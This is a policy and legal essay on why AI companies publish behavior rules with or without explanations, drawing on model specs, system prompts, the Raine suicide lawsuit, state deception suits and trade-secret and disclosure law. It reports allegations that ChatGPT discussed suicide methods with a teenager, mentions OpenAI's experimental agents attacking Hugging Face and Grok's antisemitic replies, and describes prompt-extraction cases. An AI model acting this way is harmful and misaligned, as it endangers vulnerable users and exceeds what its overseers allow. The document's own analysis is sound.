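A system prompt is unlikely to contain a company's full reasoning, because each added sentence takes processing time in every conversation. Its writers also include an explanation if they expect it to help the model behave as they want. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to recommend a particular eating disorder helpline and adds that an older one, NEDA's, has closed. Without that explanation, Claude might give the number it saw more often in training.

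Anthropic gives its longer explanations in its constitution. The May 2023 version listed 58 principles drawn from sources as varied as the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic favors "good values and judgment" over strict rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic wants Claude to accept human oversight because nobody can yet be certain of an AI's values, and presents this as suited to the current period, while people and AI systems build trust. Readers can infer from this reason that Anthropic may relax the rule later. OpenAI lists human control among its red-line principles, the commitments it treats as most basic.

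Someone who read only the prompt would therefore underestimate how much Anthropic explains. The type of document accounts for a large part of what Anthropic leaves unexplained there, but not for the difference between Anthropic and xAI, since both texts are system prompts. If xAI had explained its instructions to the Grok bot at the rate Anthropic did in the Claude prompt, the chance of finding ten in a row without a reason would be about 2%. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, because its instructions are mostly one or two sentences long and Anthropic's paragraphs have more room for a reason. But xAI has no model spec where readers could look for the missing explanations.

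OpenAI has less of an excuse for leaving out its reasons, because it writes its Model Spec mainly for people. The spec may still resemble an instruction sheet in some ways because OpenAI intended the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidance for researchers and data labelers. Data labelers produce and compare sample answers, which the company uses to train its models. They mostly need to know which of two answers is better. A reason helps them with unfamiliar cases, but they can do much of the work without one.

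OpenAI's current advice to its drafters also leaves reasons out. In March 2026, OpenAI listed five things that make for good content in the Spec:

- clear and precise wording
- rules substantive enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer breaks them
- informative examples
- examples free of irrelevant complications
- consistency and clear organization

In the article, OpenAI also gave three tests of the Spec's success. Readers should be able to form accurate expectations of the models, staff should be able to use the Spec to evaluate the models, and OpenAI should be able to revise the Spec without making it unstable. None of these requires a drafter to write down why a rule exists. Yet elsewhere in the article, OpenAI argues that people need to understand "how and why" AI treats them as it does.

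This is probably the best evidence of omission at OpenAI. An employee could follow all the published advice, write a clear and consistent rule with excellent examples, and never think to add the reason. Drafters do give reasons when they have to settle a conflict between rules. OpenAI asks its models to be warm and not to lie, so it has to explain whether they may tell white lies. It decided that they may not, partly because white lies can become flattery that works against the user's interests. OpenAI also explains its rule on translating and summarizing text, which is an exception to other rules. The profanity rule seldom conflicts with other rules, which may be why nobody explained it.

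Anthropic doesn't explain its rule about swearing either. Its prompt tells Claude to curse only if the user asks for it or curses a lot, and then sparingly. The two competitors were writing different kinds of document, but both apparently thought such a rule needed no defense. It is harder to excuse OpenAI on these grounds for not explaining its rule on creators' rights, since that rule regularly stops users from getting what they ask for.

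The reason for a rule may also appear outside the rule itself, where a rule-by-rule count would miss it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first would break the rules. The example does not include a reason, but OpenAI presents it as an application of intellectual freedom and of being non-judgmental. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 edition, similarly explains a group of rules about truth and objectivity by saying that models should help users make their own best decisions.

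Other reasons appear only in companion documents. When OpenAI added its principles for users under 18, it explained in the release notes that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries and from stronger real-world support when risks arise. Explanations scattered this way are inconvenient to find, but the company has still published them.

A full count of the Model Spec would need to allow for all this and include a suitable comparison group. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, divides the Spec into a system for ranking instructions, safety rules and performance rules. The performance rules would make a good comparison because a company risks little by explaining its rules on, say, formatting tables.

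### What developers say about their openness

xAI began publishing its prompts after an embarrassment. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated replies on X, and the company blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. As *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported, xAI then released its prompts and promised to keep publishing them. An earlier unauthorized change, that February, had led Grok to censor political content. Publication made sense as a response, because outsiders who can read a prompt can notice when someone tampers with it. They don't need to know the reasons behind the prompt for that.

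Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a now-deleted post that the company doesn't protect its prompts because "users should be able to see" what it asks Grok to do. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* preserves the post. Babuschkin's argument supports publishing rules. Users might equally want to know why xAI asks Grok to do those things, but he did not address that.

xAI has sometimes explained a rule outside the prompt. In July 2025 it found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what Elon Musk or xAI had said on the subject. It told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead, and shared the change "for transparency", according to the statement that Willison reproduces. The new instruction doesn't mention the searches, so a reader needs xAI's statement to know what problem it was meant to fix.

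That month, it also emerged that xAI had not published all of Grok's instructions. After Grok produced antisemitic posts, xAI ran experiments to find the cause and identified three lines in the instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison points out that this line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI's account of the cause is fairly believable because it made the company look careless, but its promise to publish its prompts proved less reliable. Willison blames a manual publishing process and suggests automatic updates. If he is right about the cause, this was another case of omission.

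OpenAI has given the longest account of its reasons for publishing rules. It wants the Model Spec to help outsiders tell a bug from an intended behavior, give its departments a common vocabulary and provide a list of behaviors to test. It also values publication because any change to the rules is then visible. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution and the case law that interprets it. The comparison is slightly awkward because case law consists largely of judges' reasons, and OpenAI leaves some of its rules unexplained.

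According to The Verge, OpenAI attributed the February 2025 revision to feedback and research since the first version, and the release came during an intense debate about AI behavior and safety. OpenAI also said that others in the industry were already consulting the earlier version. It evidently didn't regard the rules as trade secrets, though it might still see the test results that support them differently.

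Anthropic believes that models apply a rule better when they know its purpose, so it has a practical motive to write its reasons down. Its claim to value those reasons is more credible because it uses them to train Claude. But it could get the same benefit without publishing them, by training Claude on a private document.

Anthropic did something like this for a time. In 2025, a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude Opus 4.5, covering Claude's character and how it should treat the businesses and people who use it. Anthropic confirmed that the document was authentic and had been used in training, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic published its new constitution in January 2026, and may have been waiting until the text was ready. Still, someone who judged the company's thinking in 2025 by the 58 principles on its website would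 have missed most of what it had written.

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in any of these statements why they leave particular rules without reasons. OpenAI comes closest when it describes the limits of its Model Spec. OpenAI says the document doesn't try to include every internal policy distinction, because it is meant to make the most important decisions understandable, and that it avoids implementation details because these may change while the intended behavior stays the same. That could justify leaving the profanity rule unexplained, but it is less convincing for the rule on creators' rights, since what a model may do with other people's work is an important decision by most standards.

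A company's description of itself deserves more trust when outsiders can check it or when it embarrasses the company. OpenAI praises explicit changes, and outsiders can easily check whether it makes them by comparing the dated editions of the Model Spec it publishes. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but it doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, so users have to take its word for it.

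## Lawsuits that use published behavior rules as evidence

People suing OpenAI can compare the dated editions of its behavior rules too. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with their son, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint* and based much of it on OpenAI's behavior rules.

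### Three versions of one rule

The lawyers quote rules from July 2022, when OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT, and from two editions of the Model Spec.

| Date | OpenAI's instruction | The lawyers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Answer requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that" | OpenAI banned any discussion of suicide |
| May 8, 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the ban five days before launching its GPT-4o model, to keep users engaged |
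| February 12, 2025 | Acknowledge the user's feelings and never quit the conversation; treat self-harm as a risky situation that needs extra care, not as disallowed content | OpenAI weakened its protections again, two months before Adam died |

They compare these dates with Adam's use of ChatGPT. According to the lawyers' press sheet, *News Alert* (2025), his chats increased from a few dozen a day in January 2025 to 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

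The rules support only part of the lawyers' account. The 2022 list covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A teenager who says that life feels meaningless isn't asking for any of those things, so the text doesn't clearly require a refusal. Both later editions told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The lawyers acknowledge this, but argue that OpenAI undercut the rule by telling the model to keep talking. They also write that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content in the February 2025 edition. But *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) describes the list as new in that edition. If so, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list rather than removing it from an existing one, which sounds less damning.

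The dates don't establish when ChatGPT's behavior changed, either, because a model doesn't automatically follow a new edition of its spec. The lawyers try to connect the February instructions to ChatGPT's behavior by dividing them into three steps (acknowledge the emotion, reassure, continue the conversation) and matching these to its replies to Adam. The match is imperfect because OpenAI also told the model, in the same instructions, to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", and the worst replies in the complaint normalized it. ChatGPT may therefore have followed one part of OpenAI's rule while breaking another.

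Models often break their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against published rules, using 20 prompts for each rule and AI models as judges. Even with an OpenAI model as the judge, OpenAI's model complied in only about 76% of the tests on the company's spec, though the researchers had deliberately included difficult prompts. Some violations were harmless. For example, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule on preventing imminent harm calls for a disclaimer and generic advice. A court would therefore need to look at what ChatGPT told Adam, regardless of what OpenAI's rules required.

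### From recklessness to a deliberate choice

In the first complaint, the Raines' lawyers argued that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. The rule changes let them argue that OpenAI had also acted deliberately, since someone has to decide to replace a written rule. The lawyers described this change in their argument as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

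"Intentional" describes OpenAI's decision to change the rules. The lawyers don't accuse the company of wanting to hurt Adam, and none of their seven claims requires proof that it did. The claims are for defective design and failure to warn (each under both strict liability and negligence), unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam himself suffered before he died.

The decision matters mainly because of punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment, on top of compensation to the victim. California allows them when a plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Malice includes despicable conduct with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The Raines allege this kind of malice. According to Ostrovsky, the new theory could raise the damages, but the family's lawyers will have to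 prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

The dated rules show that OpenAI made a decision, but not what its staff knew at the time. To show what they knew, the lawyers need testimony, internal records or a stated reason.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment on the amended complaint. In its formal answer to the court in November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blamed his misuse of the product. OpenAI pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI did not explain in these arguments why it rewrote its rule.

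The case has moved slowly. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in early 2026. By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would protect the company from the strict standards of product liability law. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the Raines' negligence claims might survive, and the history of the rules would still matter to those claims.

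### How a stated reason could help or hurt

The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI changed its rules to increase engagement, meaning the time people spend with ChatGPT. They infer this motive from OpenAI's race with Google, its compressed safety testing, and the rise in its valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. They don't quote anyone at OpenAI giving engagement as the reason for the new rule.

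OpenAI had published some of its reasons, and the lawyers used them. They quote the February 2025 Model Spec on "maximizing users' autonomy" as evidence that OpenAI had shifted its priorities. They also quote a passage in which OpenAI warns that a model could cause harm by following instructions, for example by telling a user how to self-harm, and says that such cases involve "a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm". The lawyers present this as an acknowledgment of the danger, but a careful company trying to prevent the danger would also write it.

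Neither passage explains the change from refusing to staying in the conversation. The nearest thing to an explanation is an instruction that the model should help the user feel heard "rather than focusing on 'fixing' the problem". That gives a purpose for the new approach, but no reason for abandoning the old one. Suppose OpenAI had written this in May 2024:

> The model should not end a conversation because the user mentions suicide, because a flat refusal may leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to.

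This would help OpenAI rebut the engagement theory by giving a jury a humane motive to consider. OpenAI could show that it had stated that motive eleven months before Adam died, which is more convincing than an explanation that a company offers after someone sues.

The same sentence would also help the Raines. It shows that OpenAI expected people in danger to talk to ChatGPT, so their lawyers could ask why the company hadn't tested long conversations with such people more thoroughly. Evidence law slightly favors the plaintiffs, who can usually introduce a company's own statements against it. The company may first have to overcome a hearsay objection to introduce the same statements, though there is an exception for statements of motive if the judge considers them trustworthy. Mock-jury studies can help show which side the sentence helps more.

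The Raines' lawyers have already used one of OpenAI's explanations against the company. On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a blog post explaining that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Two months later, the lawyers quoted the post under a heading that began "OpenAI Now Admits That It Knew". This is good evidence that a company has reason to fear explaining itself.

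But the Raines also sued OpenAI for failure to warn. Edelson PC argues that a reasonable company would have told families that ChatGPT's protections weaken in ordinary conversations and that it no longer had to refuse to discuss suicide. A candid explanation of the new rule might have given part of that warning. A company that doesn't explain its rules may therefore avoid an admission but strengthen a failure-to-warn claim.

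The lawyers also compare the self-harm rules with the rule on copyright. OpenAI told its model to refuse requests for copyrighted material, but only to "take extra care" with suicide. They argue from this that OpenAI knew how to block a conversation and chose not to when lives were at risk. OpenAI could reply that refusing to provide song lyrics does a user little harm, while turning away a suicidal user may deprive him of his only listener. But it had never drawn that distinction in public, because it gave no reason for the copyright rule, so anyone comparing the two rules could easily conclude that OpenAI cared more about music publishers than about teenagers.

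The Raine case doesn't explain why OpenAI left those reasons out. The company wrote both editions before the Raines sued, so it can't have been reacting to their complaint, though its lawyers could have foreseen a similar one. Five months after the amended complaint, OpenAI published its long account of how it writes the Model Spec, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to give plaintiffs no more material.

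### How a published statement becomes a deception claim

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI over its public statements. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. Texas has also sued OpenAI over its statements, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

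Under these laws, a state generally has to show that a company told consumers something likely to mislead a reasonable person. In California, it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statement. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money. The Raines also make such a claim, and their lawyers point to the monthly fee Adam paid for ChatGPT Plus.

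The eight states mostly attack broad assurances. Bernard and Hendrix mention OpenAI's nonprofit status, its pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, its app's age rating, and the general claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. California's case is similar. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models in secure environments and watched them closely. The state calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

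A deception claim is harder to build on a behavior rule than on a factual statement. When OpenAI writes that its model must not encourage self-harm, it describes how it intends the model to act. That description can be true even if the model fails, although a parent might reasonably take it as a promise. Some reasons are also difficult to prove false, such as "Because we value users' autonomy." Others are factual claims, such as "Because our tests show that people are safer when the model keeps talking," and a state could ask to see the tests. A company worried about deception claims should therefore be careful with reasons that depend on facts, but it doesn't need to avoid reasons altogether.

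An incomplete reason can also mislead. If OpenAI had explained the 2024 rule solely by the needs of lonely users while its staff were discussing engagement targets, the explanation would have weakened its legal position. This is an argument against publishing false or partial reasons, and a company whose real reason is respectable can avoid the problem by stating it accurately.

Withholding information doesn't prevent these suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Disclosing problems is also risky, since the eight states quote OpenAI's recent admissions about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will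 keep improving them.

### Discovery, privilege and leaks

A jury can still learn a company's unpublished reasons, because plaintiffs in American courts can demand relevant internal documents and question employees under oath, a process called discovery. If an OpenAI employee wrote in 2024 that refusals were driving users away, the Raines could ask for that message.

The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. OpenAI's legal staff comment on drafts of the Model Spec, so some of those comments are probably privileged. But the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and a product manager can't protect an ordinary business memo by copying a lawyer on it. A company could try to avoid disclosing its reasons by never writing them down, but its staff would still have to answer questions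 under oath, and they might give conflicting answers.

Still, withholding its reasons gives a company some protection. Discovery comes only after someone sues, it is expensive, and many cases settle before it is finished. Judges can also order the parties to keep sensitive documents confidential. The coordinated ChatGPT cases stalled for a time in 2026 while they waited for a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raines' lawyers could quote the Model Spec without discovery because OpenAI had put it online. Even a state can struggle to get internal records. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

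Internal documents also leak. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal chatbot standards, a document of more than 200 pages that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called the examples erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within a day, and later that month 44 attorneys general warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for harm to children.

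By keeping the standards secret, Meta seems to have missed a chance to fix the rule quietly. If it had planned to publish them, someone would probably have asked how to justify that passage, and it is hard to think of an acceptable answer. A bad rule can survive in secret because the company doesn't have to face that question. The secrecy also made the discovery more damaging, because Meta appeared to have been hiding the rule.

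A simple calculation shows when silence pays. Suppose that publishing an awkward reason would cost a company some amount in legal and reputational damage. If the reason instead comes out after the company has concealed it, it costs *k* times as much. If the chance of that happening is *p*, silence is cheaper on average only when

$$p < \frac{1}{k}$$

If concealment triples the damage, for instance, withholding a reason helps the company only when the chance of exposure is below one in three. The chance could easily be higher for a company that attracts many lawsuits and employs thousands of people who might talk to reporters. But this calculation applies only to reasons that would hurt the company. If a reason would help it in court, as the sentence about lonely users might, the company loses that benefit by leaving the reason out.

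### The liability argument and a proposed shield

AI researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes two ways people can misuse a model in *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2024. Someone might trick the model into doing what its developer tried to prevent, or exploit something the developer trained it to do. A published spec helps outsiders tell these apart. Lambert thinks a lab could reasonably be more liable for the second kind of misuse.

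Lambert meant this as an argument for requiring model specs. He thinks that the specs would reveal few trade secrets, and that audits and transparency would be more useful at first than financial damages. Ahmed and colleagues, however, cite his point about liability as an example of the "significant potential disincentives" that may lead companies to conceal their specs. Neither work includes a statement from a developer that it concealed its spec for this reason.

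The argument also explains why a company would hide its rules better than it explains why one would publish them without reasons. Once OpenAI had said publicly that its model should stay in conversations about suicide, a plaintiff could show that the company intended this behavior. Giving reasons would reveal more about what OpenAI knew and was trying to achieve, which might be damaging, but the company had already taken the risk that Lambert describes. He also sees value in the reasons, and writes that releasing Anthropic's training principles "along with why they were used" would begin to be useful for oversight.

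Congress could change these incentives. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would make AI developers immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its model spec and a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and keep all this information up to date. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

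The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had not approved it by the end of 2025. It would not have helped OpenAI against the Raines, because Adam was not a professional serving a client. It would let a developer omit trade secrets unrelated to safety if the developer gave its grounds for doing so, but would not require it to explain why it chose each of its rules. If companies withhold their reasons because they fear lawsuits, a shield that also covered those reasons would address that fear more directly.

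### Allegations and market share

No jury has yet tested the Raines' and the states' allegations. Plaintiffs' lawyers select the passages that help them, and they make some claims only "on information and belief", meaning they believe the claim is true but don't know it firsthand. Edelson PC uses that phrase when it alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises after the May 2024 rule change. If the data exist, discovery may settle the point. The quotations from the Model Spec are much firmer evidence, because anyone can compare them with the original.

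The number of suits against OpenAI also doesn't show that publishing rules attracts lawsuits. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to state complaints cited in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If suits were proportional to market share, OpenAI would face almost as many as all its competitors combined, even if publication made no difference. Google has faced a wrongful-death claim over its chatbot without publishing a model spec. Comparing suits per user would be fairer, but people use chatbots for different purposes, and one that teenagers confide in will attract more of these cases than one that mostly writes code.

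## Trade secrets and political exposure in disclosure law

Plaintiffs' lawyers might use a developer's stated reasons, but competitors could also learn from them and politicians could object to them. Companies have raised both of these latter concerns in court, mostly when a state ordered them to disclose something. The laws they challenged concern training data and social media rather than AI models' behavior rules, so the comparison is indirect.

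### When a reason could be a trade secret

According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because other people don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A rule no longer qualifies once a company has published it. The reason for the rule can still qualify, but only if competitors could learn something valuable from it that they couldn't work out from the rule.

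Suppose a company publishes the rule "keep answers short", and its reason is that users prefer short answers. Competitors have probably guessed this already, and any of them could check it by asking a few hundred of its own users. The company would lose almost nothing by publishing the reason. But the full reason might be more like this invented one:

> In a test of two million conversations, users were 6% less likely to return the following week if answers were longer than 180 words. Our training method had been rewarding long answers, so we now apply a small penalty for every word after the first 120.

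A competitor who read this explanation would learn what length to aim for, how much length matters and how to correct the problem in training, without paying for the test. If the company had limited access to the results, the explanation could well contain a trade secret.

A company that tells its model to keep answers short could give the reason as "because users come back less often when answers are long" and still withhold the figures and the training method. This would help competitors very little, but it would reveal that the company judges its answers by whether users come back. A lawyer accusing the company of pursuing engagement could quote that. So a company might call a reason a trade secret when it is mainly worried about lawsuits.

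Rules on length, format and tone could have reasons that contain trade secrets, because companies can test these things on millions of users. So could rules that respond to a model's measured weaknesses, such as how easily people can trick it into revealing dangerous information. But rules about honesty, privacy, profanity and moral controversy mostly depend on judgments that outsiders could reach without any data, such as OpenAI's argument that white lies can become flattery. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the share of reasons that contain secrets, since a company would leave the valuable ones out of its published documents. A reasonable guess is fewer than one in five, and in most of those cases the company could remove the secret and still publish a useful explanation.

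A company can also withhold information that does not legally qualify as a trade secret. It needs that status only if it wants to sue someone for taking the information or resist a law that would make it publish.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave away

OpenAI released its Model Spec and Anthropic released its constitution into the public domain under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright. A competitor can therefore copy or adapt either document and train its own model on it. Both documents contain many reasons as well as rules, and the companies' decision to let anyone reuse them suggests that neither thinks explaining a behavior rule usually gives away something valuable. Nathan Lambert, who argued for requiring model specs, also considers them among the least revealing things a lab could disclose.

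This evidence covers only the reasons that the companies published. OpenAI may have published many harmless explanations and withheld the few that its competitors would want. It has said that it hides its models' private reasoning partly for competitive reasons, but it has given no such explanation for its silence about creators' rights. It is hard to see what a competitor would gain from knowing why a model refuses to print song lyrics.

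### Two lawsuits over secrets

Some companies regard even their rules as valuable. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to gain access, then prompting the tool to reveal its system prompts. In its complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, OpenEvidence called such instructions a "proprietary and extremely valuable asset" for any AI company. It also counted its prompt among its "crown jewels", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

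Pathway answered that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, or working out how something operates by studying it. OpenEvidence dropped the case that October, before any court had decided whether its prompt was a trade secret. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, had bought Pathway, and *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to continue its allegations in the Doximity case. OpenEvidence settled a third suit soon afterwards, according to *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). Doximity has asked a judge to dismiss the remaining suit and accuses OpenEvidence of using the courts to "stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

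These suits show that at least one AI company would go to court over its instructions to a model. But OpenEvidence was trying to keep its rules secret, which is different from publishing rules without the reasons. Other companies may also value different things. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor whom Rutgers quotes on the case, said it was still unclear what AI companies would regard as their crown jewels. Pathway's defense suggests that a reason can be a better secret than a rule, because users can discover many rules by experimenting with a chatbot but can't discover the company's test results that way.

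xAI made a broader claim in December 2025, when it sued California over Assembly Bill 2013. This law requires AI developers to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics that include its sources and size. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

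Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough and criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law remains in force while xAI appeals. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

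OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case, and xAI has posted one too. All three presumably have secrets in their training data. OpenAI's summary groups the data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, so a company may have to reveal very little.

If a court treated reasons the same way, a developer could not simply declare its reasons confidential. It would have to identify which reason contained a secret and what the secret was. It could probably do this for the test of two million conversations, but not for the reason "users prefer it".

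### Explaining why a reason is missing

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, protects secrets more precisely. The developers it covers must publish information about how they assess and reduce serious risks, but they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The proposed RISE Act would also require developers to give their reasons for omissions.

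SB 53 doesn't require anyone to explain behavior rules, but a developer could borrow the method:

> Keep answers short on phones. We have withheld part of the reason because it describes unpublished tests that our competitors could use.

The note shows readers that the company has a reason and is deliberately withholding it. It also shows which motive the company claims, while revealing almost nothing to competitors. A company that had never settled on a reason couldn't honestly use this note. It would have to write "we have no agreed reason for this rule", which readers would also find useful.

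A dishonest or lazy company could attach the same note to every rule. SB 53 partly addresses this problem, because an investigator can later compare the redacted version with the full text the developer kept. A developer could also keep its full reasons on file and let an outside auditor check a sample of them each year.

The European Union relies more on confidential disclosure. Developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with EU law. Under Measure 7.1, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks give a model spec to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, but don't have to publish it. The spec should cover the principles the model is meant to follow, how it ranks them, which topics it should refuse and its system prompt. Developers aren't specifically required to explain each rule, but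 they could include their reasons at little competitive risk. If a company did so, that would suggest it withholds its reasons from the public to protect trade secrets, but outsiders can't see what companies submit.

Opponents of disclosure laws argue that they burden small companies most. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, makes this argument on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it gains if they avoid the expense, but the argument has some merit. Suppose a company has 200 behavior rules and spends an hour on each explanation, including a lawyer's review. Those 200 hours would be about 1% of a year's working time at a company with ten employees, and a negligible share at one with thousands.

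Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while AB 2013 has no size threshold. In any case, the time required can't explain much of the silence at OpenAI, which can easily spare 200 hours.

### Why courts may protect silence on contested topics

The First Amendment would be another obstacle to a law that made companies explain their rules, because it limits the government's power to compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts may apply the less demanding intermediate scrutiny, which requires that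 the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws pass it.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, applied strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). The case concerned California's Assembly Bill 587, which covered social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Twice a year, these companies had to tell the state whether and how their terms of service defined hateful or racist posts, extremist material, false or misleading information, harassment, foreign political interference, and drug dealing.

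They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged, removed or demoted. A company that left out required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued in September 2023.

California argued that it only wanted transparency about a product, and that no company had to adopt a policy on any of these topics. The court was not persuaded, because the reports weren't advertisements and companies had no economic motive to write them. A company has to take a position on a political dispute to say whether a post about campus protests counts as hate speech. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that "its opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind."

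He also rejected the idea that a disclosure is commercial whenever it might help customers choose. He pointed out that, by that logic, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. He thought California had less intrusive options, such as asking for a sample of removed posts without asking why the company had removed them, though he did not promise that such a law would survive.

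Goldman notes that another court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar law in *Volokh v. James* (*Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024). California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the contested provisions, according to Tech Policy Press. It also paid $350,000 toward X's legal fees. Social media companies must still publish their terms of service and tell the state about changes (Washington Examiner, *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*).

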